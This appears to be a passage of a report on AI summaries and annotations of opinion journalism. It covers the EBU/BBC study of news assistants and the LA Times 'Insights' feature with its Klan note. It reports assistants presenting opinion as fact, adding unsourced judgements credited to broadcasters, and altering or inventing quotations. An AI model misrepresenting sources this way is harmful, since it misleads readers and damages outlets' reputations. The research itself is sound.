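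The browsers softened 62 per cent of right-wing articles in left-wing outlets, compared with 42 per cent of those in centrist ones. The difference was smaller for left-wing articles, at 45 per cent in right-wing outlets and 41 per cent in centrist ones. Opinion pages often print guest writers who disagree with the paper, and these results suggest that summaries might soften them more than the regular columnists. The outlet's name on the page could be the cause, much as the name of a country changed models' ratings in the experiment by Germani and Spitale. Alternatively, a conservative piece in a liberal paper may be milder to begin with and easier to tone down.

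### Softening as a gain and as a distortion

Softening the language of a news report is often an improvement. Reporters aren't supposed to take sides, so a summary that drops a loaded verb may be closer to what the report should have been. Xia and colleagues point out that partisan news increases hostility between parties and that negative news drives people away from following politics. A reader who would have closed an angry article might read a calm summary of it. But softening can also remove useful information, because a reporter's choice of emphasis can convey how urgent an event is, and visible slant helps readers recognise a biased source.

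An opinion column takes a side, so a summary that hides it leaves out the main point. In one example from the audit, an article defended Donald Trump against blame. According to Comet's summary, the author argues that blaming Trump is misleading. Edge's summary described the article as discussing whether Trump is responsible and arguing that the criticism oversimplifies key facts. Comet's summary makes the author's position clear without taking a side itself, while Edge's makes the article sound like a debate about Trump's responsibility.

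It can also be reasonable for a summary to leave out a column's anger. Anger is partly a way of getting attention, and readers can judge the reasons if the summary gives the argument without it. This works less well when the anger is part of the argument, as in the tram column, which is largely about how absurd the council's priorities are.

Softening a column can also make it less accurate. If a summary of the column about "the Islamic Republic of Tower Hamlets" calmly reported that the author believes almost everyone in the borough is Muslim, it would turn an exaggeration into a false factual claim. Anyone checking the summary would then find an error that the columnist had not made.

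The measures used by Huang and colleagues reflect both views. One rewards a summary for having many neutral sentences. Another rewards it for treating the people in the story as the original did, using the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 80 per cent of a column's sentences about the mayor are negative and 20 per cent neutral, while in the summary the shares are 30 and 70 per cent. Half of the total has to move one step, from negative to neutral, so the distance is 0.5 (a perfect match is 0). The summary has improved from 20 to 70 per cent neutral on the first measure but done badly on the second. The second is the right measure for a column, but no method in the study improved scores on it, including giving the models detailed instructions and having a larger model pick the fairest summary.

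Telling a model to avoid bias does not reliably stop its summaries from changing the author's slant. Alessa and colleagues asked models for an unbiased summary that preserved the sentiment. This lowered the rate at which Llama 3 8B changed the tone of the interviews only from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent. On reviews, it raised the rate for the smaller Llama 3.2 from 14.9 to 24.0 per cent.

More specific methods look promising. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) developed a way to keep an article's moral framing in its summary, and crowd workers and experts found that it helped without lowering overall quality. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) proposes summarising each political side of a set of opinionated articles separately, which makes a model less likely to blend them. GPT-4o already did this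 well.

Newspapers should also say when a model wrote the summary. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which disclosing the model's involvement modestly increased trust and did not make the text seem less fair. Disclosure also helps readers of a column's summary recognize that its flat tone may not be the author's.

### Summaries in other languages

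The three main studies tested only English. The closest evidence on other languages concerns accuracy rather than slant, and it suggests that summaries are less accurate in languages with less available text.

Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, had small open models summarise 200 English news articles in 24 other languages. A language model graded each summary's consistency with the facts. When the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 wrote summaries directly in the target language, its average grade was 4.57 in languages with plenty of text, such as German, and 4.08 in those with little, such as Khmer. The 2-billion-parameter version averaged 3.65 and 1.26, though the grader may be less reliable in languages with little text. For one football story, the German summary correctly put a team in the Scottish Cup semi-final, the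 Hungarian one put it in the final, and the Turkish one invented a Champions Cup.

One of their Korean examples matters more for opinion writing. The article concerned a man accused of manipulating a Wikipedia profile, who denied it. The same model summarised the article in three ways:

- When it wrote the Korean summary in one step, it reported that suspicions had been raised.
- When it summarised in English and then translated, the man had been "officially accused".
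- When it translated the whole article and then summarised, sanctions had been imposed because of the manipulation, as though his guilt were established.

A newspaper that publishes summaries in several languages could therefore change how certain an accusation sounds by switching the order in which it translates and summarizes. One example can't show which order is safest, but translating the whole article first often scored worst in the study.

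In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 summarised European Parliament debates in English and represented speeches in other languages less faithfully than English ones. A speech's position in the debate mattered more than its language. Summarising the debate in stages greatly reduced the effect of position but did little to improve how the Claude models represented speeches in other languages.

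These tests did not measure whether a summary moved left or right. The browsers' softening may also differ between languages, since *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the language of a prompt affected models' political neutrality more than the choice of model did. A newspaper could check this by having the model summarise the same columns from its archive in each language, then asking readers which side they think the author is on.

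## News assistants in fourteen languages: opinion reported as fact

Many people now ask a chatbot about the news instead of opening an article. The chatbot combines what it finds on the web into an answer, and it can fail to attribute opinions correctly. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC measured how often this happens, and the EBU published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

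Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both.

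Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising. They found that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. The most common were sourcing issues (31 per cent), such as a link to a page that did not support the sentence.

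### Opinion, added judgements and quotations

Three of the ratings matter most for opinion writing. The table gives the percentage of answers with a significant issue, calculated from the published counts.

| Assistant | Opinion and fact confused | Editorialising | Direct quotations wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 7.5 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Copilot | 5.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Gemini | 6.1 | 11.3 | 20.3 |
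| Perplexity | 6.5 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| All four | 6.5 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Lowest and highest broadcaster | 1 and 17 | 2 and 15 | 2 and 25 |

The first column covers all the answers. The second covers the 2,221 that used, or claimed to use, the broadcaster's content, and the third covers the 1,053 that contained a direct quotation.

The 6.5 per cent figure counts only answers that significantly confused opinion with fact, and another 17 per cent had a lesser problem of the same kind. The figure is also an average over 30 questions, some of which leave little room for the mistake, such as "Who is the Pope?" If all the significant cases came from ten of those questions, the rate on those ten would be almost 20 per cent.

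Results for individual questions suggest that opinion made answering harder but was not the only difficulty. Leaving sourcing aside, 40 per cent of answers about Orbán had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. But the figure was 47 per cent for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a purely factual question.

Gemini's high rate of editorialising may come partly from its habit of crediting its answers to the broadcaster. The study counted an added judgement only if readers might take it for the broadcaster's own. In 54 per cent of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE" with no link or with a link to somebody else's page. No other assistant did this in more than 4 per cent. Gemini told one German user that it was "crucial" to limit the rise in global temperatures and credited the statement broadly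 to the broadcaster ARD. If another assistant had written the same without naming ARD, the journalists might not have counted it.

### An interview about NATO and a critic of Orbán

Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does. Copilot answered that no other security guarantee of modern times matches membership, which "is considered an effective defense" against threats from outside. The source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, but Copilot left out his name, so his praise for the alliance read as fact. The phrase "is considered" made this worse by suggesting a general consensus. A sentence beginning "The politician Alexandr Vondra says" would have been accurate.

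An assistant could easily report a columnist's opinion as fact. In a news report, the journalist normally puts a name beside each opinion, and the assistant only has to keep it. In an interview, the speaker's name may appear only at the top, and everything below is in the speaker's own voice. A column works the same way, so the assistant has to add "the author says" to sentences that don't contain it.

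Gemini made a different mistake when Swedish Television (SVT) asked whether Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. It presented SVT as a source of criticism that SVT had only reported. The answer began correctly, saying that SVT and others report widespread criticism of his rule, but later referred to "critics, including SVT and other news sources". It ended by saying that "many commentators, including SVT," point out that Orbán is gradually dismantling liberal democracy. The link after that last sentence led to the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank. The answer also mentioned a Hungarian "slave law" on overtime without saying who calls it that.

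SVT called the answer "deeply troubling", because a public broadcaster depends on being seen as impartial. Newspapers have the same problem when they publish guest writers they disagree with. If the invented tram column appeared in a local paper, an assistant might tell readers that the paper considers the tram a waste of money.

Copilot did not mark an opinion as an opinion, and Gemini attributed one to the wrong party. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists these as separate failures. An instruction to name a source for every opinion might have prevented Copilot's mistake but would not have helped with Gemini's, since Gemini did name a source.

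In another case, the source really was a column, but a satirical one. Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla. Drawing on the column, Perplexity stated that arriving in a Tesla at a "left-wing" family dinner could now provoke hostile reactions and even make the owner feel ashamed. The rest of the answer was factual, and nothing marked this part as a joke.

Assistants also added judgements, often at the end. ChatGPT ended an answer about Donald Trump's tariffs by saying that "exaggerated figures and a controversial calculation method" had been used to justify them. The sentence had no source, but almost everything above it came from Radio France, so readers could mistake this judgement for Radio France's. Dutch evaluators even objected to the phrase "positive developments" in an answer on climate change, because people disagree about which measures are positive.

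### Changed words inside quotation marks

An altered quotation is harder to spot than a missing name, because readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. Perplexity altered one in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, had said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation".

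The £8,000 is unchanged, so checking the figures would not reveal the error. But the quotation is milder than what Graham said and changes the complaint. Mitigation could mean phasing the cuts in or offering other jobs, while compensation suggests a payment. The same answer contained two other quotations that the BBC's journalists could not find anywhere.

A small change in wording can also turn a statement of principle into a finding against a country. The European Parliament had said of Turkey that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity put a version of this statement in quotation marks without naming the Parliament, and changed the ending to say that the criteria "remain unmet".

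Including minor problems, 40 per cent of the answers with quotations had something wrong with them. Copilot had the lowest rate of significant errors and also quoted in the fewest answers, 190 against 262 to 311 for the others. Quoting less isn't a good solution for an opinion column, though, because a note has to quote words such as "squandered".

A newspaper can catch most altered quotations without a language model, by having a program search for the exact words in the source. This would have flagged all three Birmingham quotations. It would miss a correct quotation attributed to the wrong speaker, such as when ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair", which his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said. The search also doesn't work across languages. If an assistant quotes a German column in Polish, someone who reads both languages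 has to judge the translation.

### What the study shows about language

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says that assistants misrepresent news "regardless of language or territory". Every broadcaster found significant issues, but the share of answers with at least one ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another. The EBU's report, however, states that the researchers did not design the study to compare languages.

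Each broadcaster rated only about 30 answers per assistant, or 120 in total. If the true rate of confusing opinion with fact were 6.5 per cent everywhere, each broadcaster would expect about eight cases, and chance would put most broadcasters between three and 13. The lowest reported rate, 1 per cent, is about one case, which is not far outside that range. The highest, 17 per cent, is about 20 cases, too many to be chance.

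Something therefore set that broadcaster apart, but it may not have been the language. Some journalists may have been stricter than others, and some broadcasters' websites may be easier for assistants to search. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that 53 per cent of the answers to the German broadcaster's questions had a significant issue. The BBC's figure was 37 per cent, although both broadcasters worked in English. That figure includes some extra questions of the BBC's own, which may explain part of the gap.

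To make the ratings consistent, the EBU gave the journalists written and video briefings with examples, and each broadcaster's project team rechecked every significant issue. The recheck could remove exaggerated ratings but not add problems that a journalist had overlooked. The report gives no figure for annotator agreement. Agreement on the English sentences in the CheckThat! subjectivity task was only 0.43, so the journalists probably also differed over what counts as presenting opinion as fact.

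Assistants were significantly more likely to give at least one source link when they answered in English, a comparison that a program can make without human judgement. Without a link, readers can't check whose opinion they are reading, so lost attribution is harder to notice in other languages. The EBU suggests that English may dominate the models' training data. The Georgian broadcaster GPB found that most answers relied on English-language summaries, even though the assistants were told to use GPB's site.

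The report also contrasts two answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" ChatGPT, answering in French for Radio-Canada, said that the war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity, answering in Dutch for the Belgian broadcaster VRT, said mainly at the European Union. The difference may not come from language, because the assistants were different and their instructions pointed them to different broadcasters, whose coverage would naturally focus on their own countries.

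### Newer results and the developers' replies

In a similar BBC test in December 2024, assistants had problems separating opinion from fact in 12 per cent of 362 answers (roughly 43). In the 2025 round, they had these problems in 3 per cent of 237 answers (roughly seven), a drop too large to be chance. Accuracy improved much less, with significant accuracy issues falling from 31 to 25 per cent of answers.

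The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably made the second harder. But the organisers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which made it easier. The fall in opinions reported as fact is probably real for English answers based on BBC reporting, but it doesn't show that Czech or Georgian answers improved as much.

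The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but it doesn't appear to have published another round. It was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Other researchers have tested newer assistants, mostly on facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. The best four answered more than 90 per cent correctly. Accuracy averaged 79 per cent in Hindi and 89 to 91 per cent in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United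 States, which may have favoured English sources.

Another part of their experiment is closer to checking a column, because the questions contained mistakes. One asked what share of Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", the think tank behind the programme. The BBC article gave a figure of 53 per cent but credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform, a progressive group. A chatbot that recognised the number but overlooked the name would wrongly attribute the progressive group's figure to the Heritage Foundation.

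Four chatbots that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary English questions scored between 19 per cent (GPT-5) and 70 per cent (Grok 4) on these. Columnists make this kind of mistake too, and a model that accepts a columnist's version of events may look for evidence that fits it. A tool that checks whether the Heritage Foundation published the figure should do better than a chatbot that assumes it did.

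Two tests of chatbots gave different results. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI of more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 per cent contained a factual error. So more than half of the election answers failed only on bias or sources, where the result depends heavily on what the researchers counted as biased.

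The developers' published responses do not address opinion. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, a Reuters report, says that Reuters had asked the companies for comment and repeats their earlier statements. Google had said that it welcomes feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft that they were working on hallucinations, meaning false information that a model makes up. Copilot's answer about NATO wasn't a hallucination in this sense, since Vondra did express the opinion. On its website, Perplexity claims 93.9 per cent factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the broadcasters tested its free default version.

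### From news questions to columns

Checking or summarising a column is easier in one way than answering questions about the news, because the tool already has the text and the columnist's name. Gemini had to find out who was criticising Orbán, while a tool working from a column can attribute to the columnist every opinion that the column doesn't credit to someone else.

But a note on a column would report more opinions than most news answers do, so it has more chances to get one wrong. Suppose the answers in the EBU study reported two opinions each on average and a note on a column reports ten. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one significant confusion of opinion and fact rises from 6.5 per cent to 1 − 0.935⁵, or about 29 per cent. The true averages are unknown, and a current model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but a rate that is low for short answers can still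 be high for a note on a column.

The EBU suspects that the broadcasters' instruction to use their own reporting led Gemini to name broadcasters whose reporting it hadn't used. A newspaper may likewise want a tool to prefer its archive, and the tool could then support a correction with "according to our reporting" when the paper has never covered the subject.

The journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because they had to trace its sources. An editor could check much faster whether a note represents the columnist fairly, by reading it beside the column. If the note also cites web sources, the editor has to open those too, and the assistants failed most often on sourcing.

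## A newspaper's automatic notes on its opinion pieces: the Los Angeles Times "Insights"

On 3 March 2025, the Los Angeles Times launched Insights, a feature that puts machine-written notes beside opinion pieces on the paper's own website. The assistants in the EBU study, by contrast, operated outside the newsrooms whose journalism they misreported. Insights covers articles the paper publishes as "Voices", which include columns, editorials, commentary, reviews and criticism, but not news reports.

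A reader who presses the Insights button on an article sees three things:

- a political label, on a scale of "Left", "Center Left", "Center", "Center Right" and "Right";
- an annotated summary of the author's ideas;
- a list of "different views on the topic".

According to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*, a Californian company called Particle helps generate the labels, and the newspaper uses Perplexity's AI to identify the ideas in each article. The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day before generating sympathetic view* reports that former Twitter engineers founded Particle in 2024, so the company was very young when the newspaper began using its technology to label columnists.

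No editor or journalist reviews the notes before publication. At the launch, the newspaper said it would use readers' feedback to improve the results, which in practice left readers to find the errors. *L.A. Times Insights*, the newspaper's page on the feature, states that the editorial staff do not create the analysis. This disclosure is honest, but the notes still appear under the newspaper's name, and a reader who dislikes one is unlikely to complain to Particle.

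### The owner's case for the notes

Patrick Soon-Shiong, a medical entrepreneur who bought the paper in 2018, argued that a newspaper with only one side is "just going to be an echo chamber". In his letter introducing Insights, he wrote that more varied viewpoints would help readers "navigate the issues facing this nation". The Los Angeles Times is known for its liberal opinion pages, and readers who want the other side of an argument normally have to look elsewhere. Insights shows it to them if they click a button.

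Many journalists distrusted Soon-Shiong's motives. Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), an Associated Press report, recounts that he stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president in autumn 2024, and three of its six editorial writers resigned. The other three had left by the end of March 2025. The paper had once published unsigned editorials six days a week, but its editorial board now consisted of Soon-Shiong and the executive editor, who were usually too busy to write any. Critics accused him of trying to please Donald Trump, which he denied.

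Matt Hamilton, vice-chair of the journalists' union, said the union supported separating news clearly from opinion, but analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would do little for trust. The union also argued that the money would have been better spent on reporters. Paul Thornton, a former letters editor at the paper, likewise thought the way to improve the opinion pages was to hire more journalists.

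Soon-Shiong was also trying to add more conservative and moderate columnists. One of the new writers, Matt K. Lewis, calls himself a Reagan Republican. Lewis liked Insights and found its counterpoints "very fair". His approval matters because he was judging notes on his own work, although he is only one columnist and had just started at the paper.

### One sentence about the Ku Klux Klan

The trouble began with a column Gustavo Arellano published on 25 February, a week before the launch. It was about Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles that had removed four members of the white supremacist Ku Klux Klan from its council a century earlier. The present council had not marked the anniversary. Arellano called the Klan's presence a "stain" on the city's history and drew a lesson from it about resisting white supremacy.

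Insights added three notes under the heading "Different Views on the Topic". One of them, a single sentence whose parts each do something different, caused nearly all the outrage.

| Words in the note | What they do |
| --- | --- |
| "Local historical accounts occasionally frame" | Credit the view to other people, without naming any |
| "the 1920s Klan as a product of 'white Protestant culture'" | Report the view |
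| "responding to societal changes rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement" | Report the rest of the view |
| "minimizing its ideological threat" | Criticise the accounts for playing down the danger |

A reader who stops at "movement" will take the note as an excuse for the Klan. The words that follow are a criticism of that excuse, though the grammar makes this easy to miss.

Ryan Mac, a reporter at The New York Times, noticed the notes on 4 March and posted screenshots. The paper removed Insights from Arellano's column within hours but kept it on other pieces. By then, the public story was that a machine had defended the Klan, and some readers cancelled their subscriptions.

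The sentence makes a claim about local accounts, not about the Klan, and Arellano thought it was accurate. In a follow-up column on 7 March, he argued that the tool had not played down the Klan. As media researcher Michael Davis summarises it in a commentary for UTS (2025), the tool had noted that some local accounts play down the Klan's history in Anaheim, which was the point of the original column. Arellano had no reason to defend the tool, which he had predicted would "self-immolate the moment it encountered one of mine".

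The sentence is still hard to check, because it doesn't identify the accounts. A fact-checking system could also reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it kept the attribution when it extracted the claim. "Some local accounts say that the Klan was not a hate movement" is true, but "The Klan was not a hate movement" is false.

The note failed because it was not relevant as an opposing view. If readers take its last four words into account, the note agrees with Arellano and belongs in the summary of his column. If they ignore those words, the note is an excuse for the Klan, presented as a reply to him. The heading "Different Views" made the second reading more likely, because people expect anything under it to disagree with the author.

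An editor could quickly have changed the wording to "Some local histories play down the Klan's racism by describing it as a product of 'white Protestant culture'." But the corrected sentence is clearly not a different view. The problem was therefore partly the format, because a tool that has to find a counterargument for every column will sometimes have to choose between a bad one and something that isn't a counterargument. The A.V. Club's *It didn't take long for the L.A. Times' new AI* mocks the feature by imagining its reply to an article on why the Nazis are evil.

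The note did not change what Arellano had argued. He was harsher about the other two notes, which he called "wildly out of context". In one, unnamed critics argued that dwelling on the Klan distracts from Anaheim's "modern identity as a diverse city", and some residents dismissed recent Klan rallies as isolated incidents. Their argument is at least a real objection to a column about remembering the Klan. The other note is probably the one Futurism describes, in which some people in the area see no "formal proof" that the Klan was so bad.

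Futurism accepts that the claims were not exactly wrong but objects that they gave "oxygen" to excuses for the Klan without a rebuttal. That criticism is fair to the "formal proof" note as Futurism describes it, but less fair to the sentence about local accounts, which ends with a very short rebuttal.

### How reporters changed the note

News reports then made several of the mistakes that the broadcasters had found in chatbots. The Associated Press ended its quotation of the sentence at "movement", leaving out the criticism of the local accounts. It also quoted the note about Anaheim's identity without the word "modern", which TheWrap's version includes, so one of the two quotations is inexact.

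Other outlets dropped the attribution to local accounts. In a passage that Deseret News quotes, Forbes wrote that the tool had tried to frame the Klan as "white Protestant culture". Vice quoted the tool's whole sentence correctly but then paraphrased it as a claim that the Klan "were NOT racists".

MediaPost's *'LA Times' Pulls 'Insights' Bias Analysis From An Article On The KKK* has the oddest version. It states that "an article mentioning the Ku Klux Klan" had described the group as a product of white Protestant culture. Read literally, this attributes the view to Arellano, who had argued the opposite.

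The paper's managing editor, Hector Becerra, complained about this coverage at a staff meeting in April, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. He said the note "did not defend the KKK" and that other journalists should have been more precise. But he also called the note's writing "almost, like, backwards" and thought some people had misread it as too soft.

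Both complaints seem right. The reporters were careless, but a newspaper has to expect that people will skim a note under a column, and an editor would probably have noticed how this one would look. The careless version also persists in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of problems with AI systems, where *Report 4843* (2025) lists the case under a title in which Insights "Allegedly Justifies Ku Klux Klan's History". Anyone who uses the catalogue to count cases of AI defending extremists could include this one, although Arellano would not.

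### Opposing views that nobody holds in particular

The Klan note had an unusual subject, but its style was fairly typical. Below Lewis's column on the cruelty of Trump's policies, Insights offered the view that restricting birthright citizenship "is framed as correcting alleged exploitation of immigration loopholes". A supporter of the restrictions would not write "alleged". The word keeps the tool from endorsing the claim, but it also weakens the argument the note is supposed to present.

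According to another note, on a column by David Helvarg about cuts to the American weather and oceans agency, Trump's supporters see the cuts as part of "broader efforts to shrink government". This hardly explains why anyone should want the cuts. Supporters might argue that private companies could do the forecasting more cheaply, or that the agency duplicates other work, but the note includes neither argument. The Associated Press called the tone of such notes "flat" and "bloodless".

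So the column is written by someone who believes its argument, while the opposing view is paraphrased in a few cautious lines. Xia and colleagues measured the same softening in browser summaries, but here it affects the reply to the column. A short answer by a conservative columnist would give readers a much better idea of what the other side thinks.

The notes are also vague about who holds each view. "Critics argue", "proponents" and "local historical accounts" could refer to a large movement or to one blog post. The paper promises different views "from a variety of sources", but a link to a source doesn't show how common a view is. At The New York Times, an editor checks the sources that guest writers supply, but Insights readers have to check the sources themselves.

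Any opinion piece can get a reply, whether its writer is on the left or the right, but the overall effect depends on what the paper publishes. If 80 of 100 columns are left of centre, most of the replies will come from the right, even if the tool has no slant. Soon-Shiong would presumably call that balance, while a critic who thinks the columnists are mostly correct would call it false balance. The media columnist Margaret Sullivan thought his real aim was to push the paper towards Trump. The published notes can't show whether she was right, because a tool built to provide balance could produce the same notes.

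### A Republican on the centre left

Insights labelled Lewis's column "center-left". Lewis, who once worked for the conservative website The Daily Caller, said he guessed he was a center-left columnist, "at least for a week". He assumed he got the label for criticising Trump, and took it as a sign that such labels mean little.

The label may be correct as a description of the column. The paper's page describes it as showing where "the views expressed" may fall on the political spectrum, so it applies to the column and not to its author, and opposition to Trump's deportations is more common on the left. But a reader will easily take the label as a description of Lewis, and that description is wrong.

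The label is also not very informative. Euronews (2025) found the same one on a column by Jackie Calmes that compared Hannah Arendt's view of Nazi Germany with the Trump administration, and Davis found it on the other column he tried. Three columns are too few to show a pattern, although the commercial models that Kennedy and colleagues tested also tended to place articles too close to the centre. No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for Particle's labels.

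Even an accurate label could do harm. Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argued that the ratings make opinion pieces less persuasive because readers find it harder to change their minds. For example, a Republican who dislikes the deportations might listen to Lewis, a fellow Republican who says so. But a reader who sees "Center Left" at the top of Lewis's column might decide, before reading his argument, that agreeing with him means agreeing with the other camp.

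Davis similarly argues that readers on the centre left may feel they are in good company, while the readers Soon-Shiong wants to reach are more likely to leave. Mariel Garza, the editorials editor who resigned over the Harris endorsement, thought the labels could offend both readers and writers and called the idea "an insult to intelligence".

These arguments aren't backed by measurements. The effect would be easy to test by showing the label to a random half of readers and asking both halves how far they agree with the column. If readers ignored the label, the two halves would give similar answers. The Associated Press asked the paper how readers were responding to Insights and got no answer, and the paper doesn't seem to have published any results since.

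### The bias meter and the state of Insights in 2026

Insights is separate from the "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong talked about in late 2024, though many people call it that. Journalists worried that he would apply the meter to news as well as opinion. The paper never launched a meter of the kind that AllSides displays, and in April 2025 Becerra told the staff, "Thank God there is no real bias meter."

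The confusion is understandable, since Insights does rate the politics of each piece. The difference is partly in the name, because a "bias" rating would treat a columnist's job of giving opinions as a failing. TheWrap had to add a clarification to its article on Becerra's remarks, and its headline that the paper had "moved on" from the meter could still make readers think Insights was gone.

In July 2026, the Los Angeles Times's own page still described Insights in the present tense, as a feature that "delivers AI-generated analysis on Voices articles". This is good evidence that the paper had not formally withdrawn it, but weaker evidence of how many new columns carried notes. The page doesn't identify the models behind the feature, which may have changed since the Klan episode. A newer model might well have written a clearer sentence, but it would still have had to provide a "different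 view".

### Checking before publication

A newspaper could instead show the machine's findings to an editor, who would decide what to do with them before the column appears. No newspaper seems to have published measured results for such a tool on opinion pieces in any language.

The nearest documented example is for reporters. Editor & Publisher's *When AI spots a pattern in news coverage*, a November 2026 interview, discusses Perspectify, a product that answers questions about how the media cover a subject. In the example, an AI summary describes right-wing coverage of the congressman Jim Jordan as "generally favorable". Jakub Leps of the company Newsmatics shows how a reporter can trace that answer to the underlying articles before using the phrase in a story.

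Leps warns that a few opinion pieces, or one story published under several newspaper names, can make a pattern look broader than it is. Suppose a search finds ten articles, eight of them favourable. If five of the eight are copies of the same story, only four of six different articles are favourable. If two of those four are opinion columns, the news coverage is split two to two, and "generally favorable" is wrong.

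The same procedure would have helped with Insights. An editor who traced "critics argue" to its source might have found a local campaign or a single letter-writer, and could have worded the note accordingly. With Perspectify as Leps describes it, the AI's description is a lead that a reporter can reject, while Insights publishes its output directly. Still, the interview is a company's account of how people should use its product. It gives no error rates and doesn't show whether reporters on a deadline open the articles.

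Written rules on using AI to translate or summarise opinion pieces are just as hard to find, but publications have taken positions on whether AI may write them. The American magazine Current Affairs bans AI and promises to stay "handmade" (Current Affairs' *Why We're Banning AI*). By contrast, Paul Gigot, who runs the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages, called AI "a fact of modern life" in defending an article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that criticised the Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market. TagTeam's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* recounts that a detection program rated the text as entirely AI-written, and that Druckenmiller said he used AI for everything he writes, much as he uses a calculator for maths.

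Druckenmiller had signed the machine-generated text and could answer for it, but nobody signs the notes in Insights, and the columnists didn't write them.
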